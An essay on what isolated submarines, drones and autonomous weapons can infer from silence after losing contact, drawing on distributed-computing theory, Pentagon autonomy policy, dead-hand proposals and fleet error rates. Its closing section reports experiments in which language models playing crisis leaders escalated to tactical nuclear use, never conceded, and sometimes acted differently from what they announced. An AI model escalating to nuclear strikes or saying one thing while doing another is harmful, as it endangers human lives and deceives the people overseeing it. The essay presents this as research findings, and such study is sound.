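Suppose headquarters broadcasts a recall and the submarine receives it. The crew and headquarters now both know that the war is over, but headquarters will not know that the crew knows until somebody sees or hears from the submarine. The American destroyer crews above B-59 were in much the same position when they signaled the submarine to surface without knowing whether its captain had received the code for those signals.

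Silence from submarines makes it hard to negotiate a ceasefire. A government can promise the enemy that it has ordered its submarines to stop, as Dönitz did in May 1945, but it cannot promise that they have all heard the order. If a submarine then sinks a ship, the enemy cannot tell whether the captain missed the order or the government never sent it.

Headquarters cannot find out whether every crew received a recall by asking only for objections. It could announce that any crew unable to comply must surface and report by noon, and that it will take silence as agreement. But a crew that missed the recall would also have missed the announcement, so it would be as silent as a crew that agreed.

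The crew also cannot make up for a missing message by thinking harder. Headquarters may have sent a recall that a storm drowned out, or it may have sent nothing. If the crew's records would be identical in both cases, any fixed rule for acting on them must lead to the same action. If the captain decides by rolling dice, the odds of each action are the same in both cases.

Halpern and Moses define a party as knowing a fact if the fact is true in every possible history that fits what the party has observed. Under this definition, a party already knows everything that follows from its observations, however long that would take to work out. The impossibility results hold even for a party that reasons perfectly, so a faster computer would not avoid them.

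The crew can still use Bayes' rule to work out which of the two histories is more likely, but they need a further observation to learn which one happened.

### When a slow sender looks like a dead one

Silence can show that a sender has stopped only if there is a limit to how late its messages can be. In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), Fischer, Lynch and Paterson considered a group of computers that each start with 0 or 1 and must all agree on one of the two. The network eventually delivers every message, but there is no limit on the delay, no shared clock and no way to detect that a computer has stopped. They proved that no procedure can guarantee a decision if even one computer may stop without warning.

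Their proof first shows that the starting preferences cannot always determine the result. If they did, there would be two sets of preferences that differed for only one computer but led to different decisions. If that computer sent nothing, the others could not tell the two sets apart and would have to reach the same decision in both cases, which is a contradiction. At least one set of preferences therefore leaves the result open. The proof then shows that a badly timed delay can always keep it open for another step. The computers may wait forever because they cannot safely decide without a computer that might be dead or just slow.

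Fischer and colleagues wrote that their result shows a need for more realistic assumptions about timing, or for a less demanding goal, such as reaching a decision with probability 1. They did not claim that agreement is impossible in practice.

A captain who waits "long enough" for a message assumes a limit on how long it could take to arrive. In peacetime, the broadcast schedule may give him a good estimate of that limit. After an attack, nobody can tell him the longest a surviving government might take to repair a transmitter, so no length of silence can prove that the government is gone.

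### Giving silence an agreed meaning

If the timing is reliable, people can use silence as a message. Lamport's *Using Time Instead of Timeout for Fault-Tolerant Distributed Systems* (1984) requires that a message arrive within a fixed delay δ, that any two clocks agree to within a margin ε, and that the receiver can tell where a message came from. If a sender is due to send something at time T, the receiver waits until its own clock shows T + δ + ε. If nothing has arrived by then, it acts as if it had received an empty message whose meaning was fixed in advance.

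Suppose a message is due to be sent at noon, can take up to ten minutes to arrive, and the two clocks may differ by one minute. If nothing has arrived by 12:11, the receiver can treat the silence as an empty message. But a dead sender would produce the same silence. Lamport notes that where computers can fail only by stopping, one possible meaning of the empty message is "I have failed".

Putting the sending time on messages also helps when all of them get through. Halpern and Moses imagine a link on which a message arrives either at once or after a delay of ε. The sender has to wait ε to be sure the message has arrived. The receiver does not know whether the message was delayed, so it has to wait another ε after receiving it to be sure the sender is sure. Each further level of one party knowing what the other knows takes longer, and the message never becomes common knowledge. If the message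 states when it was sent and both parties have the same clock, they reach every level at the same moment, ε after the stated time.

Goren and Moses (2018), in *Silence*, asked what the receiver can infer when some of the senders may have crashed. In their model there are more than two computers, which share a clock and exchange messages in rounds. The links are reliable, and no more than f computers crash. One of them, j, starts with a value of 0 or 1 that the others do not know. A message chain from j to i is a message from j to i, or a series of messages that leads from j to i through other computers. Their main result is called the Silent Choir Theorem:

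*If computer i knows at time m that j's value is 1, and there has been no message chain from j to i, then m > 0 and |F ∪ S| > f.*

F is the set of computers that crash at any point in that history. S is the set of computers that a message chain from j has reached by time m − 1, including j itself. |F ∪ S| is the number of computers in F, S or both.

To see why, suppose the two sets together contained at most f computers. Then in another possible history, j's value was 0, and j and every computer that heard from it crashed before they could tell any others. Computer i would observe the same thing in both histories, so it could not know that the value was 1. Goren and Moses also show that if more than f senders must each speak up unless they know that a fact is true, and all of them stay silent, then the fact is true.

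Suppose that at most one of a headquarters, a relay station and a submarine can fail. In the first round, headquarters tells the relay station if there is no war. In the second, headquarters and the relay station must each send the submarine an alarm unless they know there is no war. If the submarine hears nothing, at least one of the two senders was working and stayed silent because it knew there was no war. If headquarters were the only sender, its silence would prove nothing, because it might have failed. An alarm is weaker evidence than silence here, because the relay station would also send one if headquarters had failed before the first round.

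If an attack destroys both senders before either sends an alarm, the submarine's crew will hear nothing and wrongly conclude that there is no war. A third or fourth relay station would help only if an attack could not destroy them all before one sent an alarm. Engineers can often estimate f, the number of senders that might fail, from how often machines break down. In a war, f also depends heavily on the enemy, who wants to make it as high as possible.

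Silence carries information only if the sender would have sent something in other circumstances. Goren and Moses therefore see silence as a way to shift communication from one situation to another. In a database, a designer can let silence mean that everything is normal, so that messages are needed only when something goes wrong. *Null Messages, Information and Coordination* (2022) adds that what silence conveys depends on the circumstances in which the sender stays silent.

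### "Attack if you hear nothing"

Suppose headquarters broadcasts "hold" every six hours, and a submarine that misses a broadcast must treat the silence as an order to attack. This is a fail-deadly rule that, unlike Perimeter, needs no other evidence. The crew waits ten minutes for the message, plus one minute for any difference between the clocks. If the message hasn't arrived by eleven minutes past the hour, the crew infers that it has been ordered to attack. This inference is valid only if all the assumptions in the table are true.

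| Assumption | How a war or crisis can break it |
|---|---|
| Headquarters can always send "hold" when it wants to | A conventional strike, sabotage or a power cut stops the transmitter while the leaders are alive |
| The signal reaches the submarine and its receiver works | An enemy jams the broadcast, or hunters force the submarine too deep to hear it |
| Every message arrives within ten minutes | Headquarters moves to a slower backup, or urgent traffic delays the broadcast |
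| The two clocks agree to within a minute | A long patrol without time signals lets them drift apart |
| The crew can tell who sent a message | An enemy with captured codes broadcasts "hold" after destroying headquarters |
| Both sides are following the same version of the rule | Headquarters changes the schedule and the submarine misses the change |

Clock drift is the smallest of these problems. Lamport says that clocks normally run at the same rate to within one part in 10,000, and often to within one part in a million. Over sixty days, that amounts to a drift of about five seconds to nine minutes, which the crew can allow for by waiting a little longer.

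The first two assumptions are much more dangerous. A sixty-day patrol includes 240 broadcasts. If the submarine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing each one in peacetime, and misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.999²⁴⁰, or about 21 per cent, so roughly one patrol in five would end with an unwanted order to attack. Waiting for several missed broadcasts in a row would prevent most of these unwanted orders, but not those caused by a broken antenna.

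A single wartime strike could also break several assumptions at once by stopping the transmitter, forcing headquarters onto a slow backup and leading it to change the schedule. If a unit then mistook silence for an order to attack, headquarters could not correct it, because the correction would not get through. Anyone able to jam or destroy the transmitter, including a third country that wanted the other two at war, could in effect give the order to attack.

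Under a fail-safe rule, a unit attacks only if it receives a coded message. This does less harm when it goes wrong, because a fault, a storm or a jammer can block a real order but not create a false one. The four-hour rule for British Polaris submarines was a sensible compromise, under which the agreed response to silence was only that the captain should open the first envelope.

### Whether a high probability is enough

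One reply is that commanders never act on certainty. They need only a good enough chance that the other party will do its part, so it should not matter much that common knowledge is out of reach. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, made this idea precise as common p-belief. An event is common p-belief if the parties are in a situation where each assigns a probability of at least p to the event, and at least p to all of them being in that situation. This resembles Halpern and Moses's description of common knowledge as a single situation, with knowledge replaced by a sufficiently strong belief.

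The reply is largely right, as the example of the two ships shows. Suppose they had agreed beforehand that Alpha would send a single message if the harbour was open, that Bravo would not answer, and that both would then attack. Once Alpha has sent the message, it is 99 per cent sure that Bravo has it. If Bravo receives it, Bravo is sure that Alpha sent it. They then have common p-belief that the harbour is open, with p equal to 0.99, well above the two-thirds they need. Alpha's expected gain from attacking is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 2, or 0.97.

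If the radios keep acknowledging each other's messages, the ships never reach common p-belief for any p of one-half or more. No matter how many messages arrive, one ship always thinks it slightly more likely than not that the other is a step behind. The replies make the ships worse off, because the chance that Alpha's message failed is 1 per cent when it is sent but rises to about 50 per cent if an expected answer doesn't come. A navy whose submarines never acknowledge orders avoids this problem, because it learns nothing from their silence.

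Common p-belief is much stronger than a similar-sounding condition that takes each statement in the chain separately: Alpha thinks it likely that the harbour is open, Alpha thinks it likely that Bravo thinks so, and so on. *Approximate Common Knowledge Revisited* calls this weaker condition iterated p-belief and shows that it can hold almost all the time for an event that is never common p-belief, even if common p-belief is tested at a much lower p, still above one-half. Two commanders could therefore find each statement in the chain likely and still not have good enough reason to act together.

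The required probability also rises with the stakes, as it does for a unit deciding whether war has begun. If a lone attack would do 99 times as much harm as a joint attack would do good, each ship would need to be 99 per cent sure that the other would join in. Even the single message in the example would only just make that probability high enough.

A link that works 99 per cent of the time in peacetime might work far less often in war. If only 60 per cent of messages got through, Alpha could no longer attack after sending just one, even at the original payoffs. It could repeat the message, and if the failures were independent, five attempts would bring the chance that at least one arrived back to about 99 per cent. But if Bravo's antenna were broken, repeating the message would not help.

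A poor link also makes silence harder for Bravo to interpret. With the good link, Bravo could be 99 per cent sure that the harbour was closed if it received nothing. If 40 per cent of messages fail and Alpha sends only one, silence leaves about a 28 per cent chance that the harbour is open and Bravo has missed the order. That chance is still too low to justify an attack, but Bravo can no longer be confident that nobody is waiting for it.

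## What an automated agent should do when contact is lost

Engineers and commanders have to choose how an uncrewed weapon will respond to lost contact before it is launched, when they cannot know why the link will fail. Their choice applies to every copy of the weapon. A submarine captain who hears nothing can debate with his officers what the silence means.

### What uncrewed weapons do now

Drone operators call a broken control link a lost link, and most drones have a setting for it. Owners of small drones that run ArduPilot, a widely used open-source autopilot, can set them to land, return to their launch point, retrace their path or carry on with a preprogrammed mission. Larger military drones such as the American MQ-9 Reaper follow a route the crew stored in advance, typically to a place where they can circle until the crew regains control.

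These routines can fail. In September 2009 an armed Reaper drone over Afghanistan stopped responding to its crew and headed for the border with Tajikistan, so an American fighter shot out its engine. The crew regained contact as the drone came down and steered it into a mountain. In August 2010 a software fault kept a Navy Fire Scout, a helicopter drone, from turning back after it lost its link. It strayed into restricted airspace near Washington before its operators recovered it.

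Some weapons operate without a communications link. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1980s, circles over an area, searches for radar signals and dives at their source without further input.

In Ukraine, jamming has pushed both armies towards weapons that keep working after losing contact. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* cites an estimate that drones cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties. Many are small craft that a pilot steers by live video, which a jammer near the target can cut in the last seconds. Some drones now trail a thin optical fibre, which radio jamming cannot affect. With others, the pilot locks on to a target and software then steers the drone to it, even if the signal disappears. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst who studies Ukraine's drone industry, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of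 drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Such figures tend to come from people who make or fly the drones, so the true gain may be smaller.

A pilot who locks on has already decided that there is a war and that this vehicle is a target. Lock-on usually comes only moments before impact, so very little can change in between.

Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-powered torpedo that can carry a nuclear warhead, is a more worrying case. Vladimir Putin said in October 2025 that Russia had just run one on its reactor for the first time. It is usually reported to operate at a depth of several hundred metres or more, far too deep for VLF radio to reach. An ELF transmitter might reach it with a very short signal, if the torpedo has a suitable antenna. Russia has not published what Poseidon does when it is out of contact. If it carries on, the last chance to recall it may come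 soon after launch. At 100 kilometres an hour, it would take more than three days to cross 8,000 kilometres of ocean, which is long enough for two governments to agree a ceasefire.

### What the Pentagon requires

The United States has had a public policy on autonomy in weapons since November 2012. Ashton Carter issued it as deputy defence secretary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Twenty-five years earlier, he had studied sensors that share a failure mode.

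In its original policy, the Department of Defense required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to make sure that, if communications were degraded or lost, the weapon would not select and attack any target that "an authorized human operator" had not already chosen. A drone that lost contact could still finish an attack that a person had begun.

The current text, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not include the clause. The nearest equivalent is a general rule that a weapon must complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits its commanders intended. If it cannot, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". A weapon with no link cannot obtain that input, so it must stop when it reaches those limits, but losing contact does not by itself require it to stop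 sooner.

The change is smaller than it looks because the directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to attack only targets that an operator has selected. A drone built to choose its own targets after losing contact would therefore have an autonomous mode. Three senior officials would have to approve it before development and again before it entered service, unless it fell under one of a few exemptions.

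That review is a weaker safeguard than a ban. The deputy secretary can waive it in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. The directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, according to an article in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal. The directive also does not apply to mines or autonomous cyber weapons.

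The directive is harder to apply to weapons that a person supervises. It defines these as autonomous weapons whose operators can step in and end an attack before it does unacceptable damage, even if the system has failed. It lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. On a strict reading, the operator must therefore be able to stop the weapon after the link is lost, which requires either a second link or a weapon that stops by itself. The directive does not specify which. It also says that minimising failures "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets", so it was clearly not meant to make every weapon that loses contact hold its fire.

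A weapon's behavior may depend on a setting. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. A commander under heavy jamming would be tempted to change the setting.

On 5 June 2026 Donald Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, requires a review every year after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. In a letter to the defence secretary, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego raised the concern that a quick revision could shorten testing or limit commanders' judgement over the use of force (Gallego, 2026). The Pentagon does not seem to have published a new text by early October,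 so the 2023 version is probably still in force. On 30 September the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply autonomous systems across the armed forces, so the gap over lost links is likely to affect more weapons.

### Four rules

Suppose an armed uncrewed boat loses contact while watching a strait between two hostile countries. Its designers could have given it any of four rules to follow. The table shows how each rule would work in three possible situations. In the last column, the boat already had orders to sink enemy supply ships when it lost contact.

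| Rule | A relay fails in peacetime | The enemy cuts the link and attacks | The war ends during the silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | No attack | The boat takes no part in the defence | The boat stops sinking ships |
| Continue the last order | The boat keeps watching | The boat keeps watching, unless its orders cover an attack | The boat goes on sinking ships |
| Act if stated conditions hold | No attack, unless the fault also imitates the conditions | The boat fights if the attack matches the conditions | The conditions may still seem to hold, so the boat may fight on |
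| Judge afresh | Depends on how the software reads the evidence | The boat may recognise an attack that nobody foresaw | The boat may recognise the peace, or dismiss the signs of it |

Designers who want an agent to stop when it loses contact still have to decide which of its functions should stop. A boat that shuts off its engine in a shipping lane is a hazard, and an aircraft cannot simply halt. To prevent an accidental war, the weapon needs to stop attacking, but it can go on steering, listening and avoiding collisions.

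Continuing the last order is only as safe as the order itself. An uncrewed boat does no harm if its order was to watch. If its order was to hunt supply ships, it could keep attacking after the war ends, as the Confederate raider Shenandoah did in 1865, but with no crew to read the news in captured newspapers. A sea mine is the simplest case, and it can sink a ship decades after the war has ended.

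Commanders can prepare for an attack that destroys their communications by setting conditions for fighting in advance, as they did with the Soviet Perimeter system. The conditions have to be precise enough to exclude a collision or a smuggler's gunfire, and an enemy who learns them can avoid meeting them or fake them. They also need a way to expire, because a rule to fight once missiles have landed and headquarters is silent is still satisfied long after the last missile has landed.

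Fresh judgement is the only one of the four approaches that can handle events nobody foresaw. For the same reason, it is the hardest to test before the weapon enters service. Onoda reassessed the evidence for almost thirty years and wrongly concluded each time that the war was still going on, and headquarters could not have predicted his next raid.

Designers could let the software call off an attack if it finds signs of peace or doubts the target, but never let it begin one on its own. An enemy could fake signs of peace, and some legitimate attacks would fail as a result. But an error or deception could no longer lead the software to start a war on its own, which seems well worth some failed attacks.

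### Permission that runs out

Permission that expires at a set time unless headquarters renews it is older than electronics. The 1907 Hague Convention on submarine mines bans drifting contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. It also bans torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing their target.

Computer networks use the same technique, called a lease. A central server lets another computer use a file for, say, ten seconds. If the server loses contact with that computer, it can safely give the file to a different one after waiting ten seconds plus a margin for clock error.

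For a weapon, suppose that permission expires at time E, that the weapon's clock and the one at headquarters never differ by more than ε, and that anything the weapon fires reaches its target within a time τ. Then headquarters knows that the attacks will be over by

E + ε + τ

Suppose headquarters renews permission at noon for six hours, the clocks agree to within a minute, and the missiles fly for at most twenty minutes. If headquarters sends no further renewals, its weapons, including those that have lost contact, will have finished attacking by 6:21 p.m.

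A timer that stops a weapon unless headquarters renews its authorization would help with a ceasefire. A government could promise the enemy that its weapons would stop by a stated time, without knowing whether any of them had received an order to stop. The enemy would have to believe that the timers exist and work, and headquarters would have to be sure that nobody else could forge a renewal.

How long a permission to attack should last is a trade-off. If headquarters renews a six-hour permission every hour, a drone can miss five renewals in a row and keep its authority. But an enemy can end that authority by jamming the link for six hours, and a drone that misses a ceasefire can go on attacking for nearly six hours. A short limit suits weapons that can start a new fight, while permission to steer home need not expire.

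The opposite arrangement makes silence the trigger, as in the earlier rule that a submarine attacks if it misses any of four daily "hold" broadcasts. If 100 submarines each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of missing any given broadcast, the chance that the rule wrongly requires at least one to attack on a given day is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 33 per cent.

Both arrangements depend on a regular signal. If that signal fails by accident, expiring permission leaves headquarters unable to use a weapon for a while, whereas the switch sets off an attack that destroys a city or a ship.

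### A hundred agents

An error rate that seems tolerable in one machine can be disastrous in a fleet. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 1 per cent chance a day of wrongly inferring that war has begun. If they err independently, the chance that none does is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so at least one is wrong on about 63 per cent of days. Cutting that to 1 per cent of days would require each agent to err no more than about once in 10,000 days. Keeping the chance of any error to 1 per cent over a sixty-day patrol would require each to err no more than about once in 600,000 days.

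But the agents are unlikely to err independently. If they all receive messages through one relay, a fault there cuts them all off at once. If they all run the same model, an odd radar echo that misleads one will probably mislead any other that sees it. In the next table, each agent's error rate stays at about 1 per cent a day, and only the share of errors caused by faults that affect all 100 agents varies.

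| Source of the errors | At least one agent errs | All 100 err |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 63% of days | Practically never |
| Half independent, half shared | 40% of days | 0.5% of days |
| All shared | 1% of days | 1% of days |

In every row, an average of one agent a day is wrong. Sharing means errors occur on fewer days, but on some of those days the whole fleet is wrong together. A navy might recover from one boat attacking by mistake by apologising and paying compensation. If a hundred boats attacked in the same minute, it could hardly explain that away, and the other side would be right to see it as a war.

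Voting among agents protects only against errors they make independently. If at least two of three agents must agree before any acts, and their errors are independent, the vote is wrong on about 0.03 per cent of days. If half the errors are shared, it is wrong on about 0.51 per cent, or 17 times as often. Voting also requires the agents to communicate with one another, which they may be unable to do if the fault is in a relay they share.

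Buying software from several teams protects against shared errors less well than one might hope. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple missile-defence problem. Across a million test cases, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Language models from different companies may share even more weaknesses, since they are trained on much of the same text.

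Independent errors can also become shared through the agents' actions. If one boat wrongly fires on a warship and the warship fires back, the other 99 boats detect real gunfire. Any rule that counts gunfire as evidence of war would then favour attack, and by that stage attacking might be correct.

### If the enemy can cut the link

The best argument against stopping when contact is lost comes from wars already under way. If every drone went home when it lost its signal, a jammer would be a cheap and nearly complete defence. The article in War on the Rocks says that the American military is preparing for combat in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications, which makes autonomous weapons increasingly critical. It argues that people should use their judgement before they deploy a weapon, rather than supervise it in flight.

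The success of lock-on drones in Ukraine is a reasonable argument for weapons whose targets and limits a person has set. But those drones are used in a war that everyone involved already knows is under way. In peacetime, an automated weapon that lost contact would have to use the silence as evidence of whether war had begun, and silence is far too weak as evidence for that. The drones' success therefore does little to support weapons that could start a war when they lose contact.

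One advantage of having an automated agent attack when it loses contact is that an enemy who knows this has a good reason not to cut the links. But this deterrent doesn't prevent unintended outages, such as those caused by a solar storm or a technician installing a faulty update.

An automated weapon that loses contact can avoid part of the dilemma by hiding and waiting. If it stops attacking but survives, it can fight later, so an enemy who cuts the link gains only a delay. This suits an uncrewed submarine with months of power, or a vehicle that can shut down under camouflage and listen, but not a small drone with half an hour of battery. Commanders who want this option need to buy weapons that are able to wait.

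An agent can also take reversible steps to regain contact, such as changing frequency, climbing, raising an antenna or returning to the last place where it had a signal. But a transmission can reveal the agent's position, and a drone that flies home can lead the enemy to its crew. If a relay failed and a hundred armed boats sped towards an enemy coast to find a better signal, the other side could easily mistake them for an attack. Wherever possible, an agent should move away from the other country when it searches for a signal.

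Another proposal is to let an isolated agent defend itself but not start an attack. US Department of Defense policy already treats the two differently. The 2012 version let supervised autonomous weapons intercept attacks on manned installations and platforms without senior review. The current version extends this exemption to weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, provided they select only materiel targets such as incoming missiles.

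The distinction is sound, but it can fail in a confused encounter. Savitsky's written orders allowed him to answer an armed attack, and camera flares would have been enough to make him think he was under attack. A narrower rule would let the agent shoot down a missile about to hit it, but not fire at the ship that launched it. An uncrewed boat also has much less to defend than a submarine with dozens of men aboard. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said that killing people over an unmanned aircraft would be disproportionate. Designers should accept losing the boat rather than risk a war.

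### An American "dead hand"

In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists on nuclear deterrence, published *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*. They argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were shortening the time a president would have to detect an attack, decide and give an order. They proposed an artificial intelligence system that would detect an attack and direct American forces according to responses chosen in advance.

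This is pre-delegation to software. A president would still decide how to respond to an attack, but in advance, and the system would judge whether the attack had happened. Lowther and McGiffin worried mainly about having too little time to decide, rather than about losing contact. But an attack fast enough to kill the president before he could decide would leave the system in much the same position as Perimeter's bunker crew.

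*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because they reduce human control. An enemy cannot count on a person losing their nerve. But if nobody can stop the system from carrying out a threat, nobody can stop it from responding to a false alarm.

Jack Shanahan, the general who then ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, rejected the proposal within weeks. He was one of the department's strongest advocates of AI, but opposed using it for nuclear command and control. Such a system would also have no records of real nuclear attacks to learn from. Its designers would have to train it on simulations and false alarms, and would not know whether it could recognise a real attack until one came. The United States also needs such a system less than the Soviet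 Union did, because its hidden submarines do not have to fire within minutes.

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. Britain and France joined it in a similar statement that year. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia had made no comparable public pledge by then. The Straits Times reported in October 2026 that security experts from the United States and China had called for safeguards on military AI, including in nuclear weapons.

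None of these pledges is a treaty with inspections, and they do little to solve the problem of isolation. Under a pledge that a human must decide, a machine that has lost contact with all humans must not fire. But Perimeter, as Yarynich described it, would also satisfy the pledge, because there were officers in the bunker, even though they could check little. The pledges also do not cover conventional weapons, and a conventional weapon could start a war that later becomes nuclear.

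### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to test how language models behave as leaders in a crisis, and the results bear on the fourth rule, fresh judgement. The question has become more practical. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in February and March 2026 the Pentagon took "unprecedented coercive actions" against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to remove contract terms barring the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons.

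Payne had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and announced an intention. Each then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the other side's choice for that turn. The action could differ from the announcement.

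All 21 games involved nuclear threats or posturing by at least one side. The table shows how often each model went further.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages are out of 14 appearances per model, so the 14 per cent for GPT-5.2 means two games. In both, the model chose a less extreme action and a random accident turned it into all-out war. Payne had built these accidents into the simulation. They occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one, and only the side that suffered the accident knew about it. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. No model picked any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when it was losing.

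GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne warns that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole difference. If they explain even part of it, designers should be wary of giving a model a rule such as "decide by six o'clock if nobody has answered".

These results fit earlier work that Payne cites. In a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. In a study by Lamparth and colleagues, models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a US-China crisis scenario, and highly sensitive to how it was framed. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers escalation, proliferation, non-proliferation and arms control.

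Payne does not describe loss of contact in his main account of the game or in his summaries of the earlier studies. His players always know that a crisis is under way, and each learns what the other did on the previous turn. They also play to win territory, which may encourage escalation. His hidden accidents come closest to an isolated unit's problem, because one side sees an attack and cannot tell whether anyone intended it. But that side still knows the attack happened. The experiments therefore cannot show how often a model would mistake a failed relay for a war, or whether it would accept news of peace. The three models tested are also no longer the newest.

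A direct test would be fairly easy to build. Researchers could give a model the role of the boat in the strait, feed it ordinary messages for several simulated days and then cut them off. In some runs a relay would have failed, in others war would have begun, and in others a war would have ended. The evidence available after the cut would range from almost none to plenty. The researchers could then count false alarms and missed wars under each of the four rules. They could also run the same cases through many copies of one model, and then through models from different companies, to see how often they all make the same mistake.
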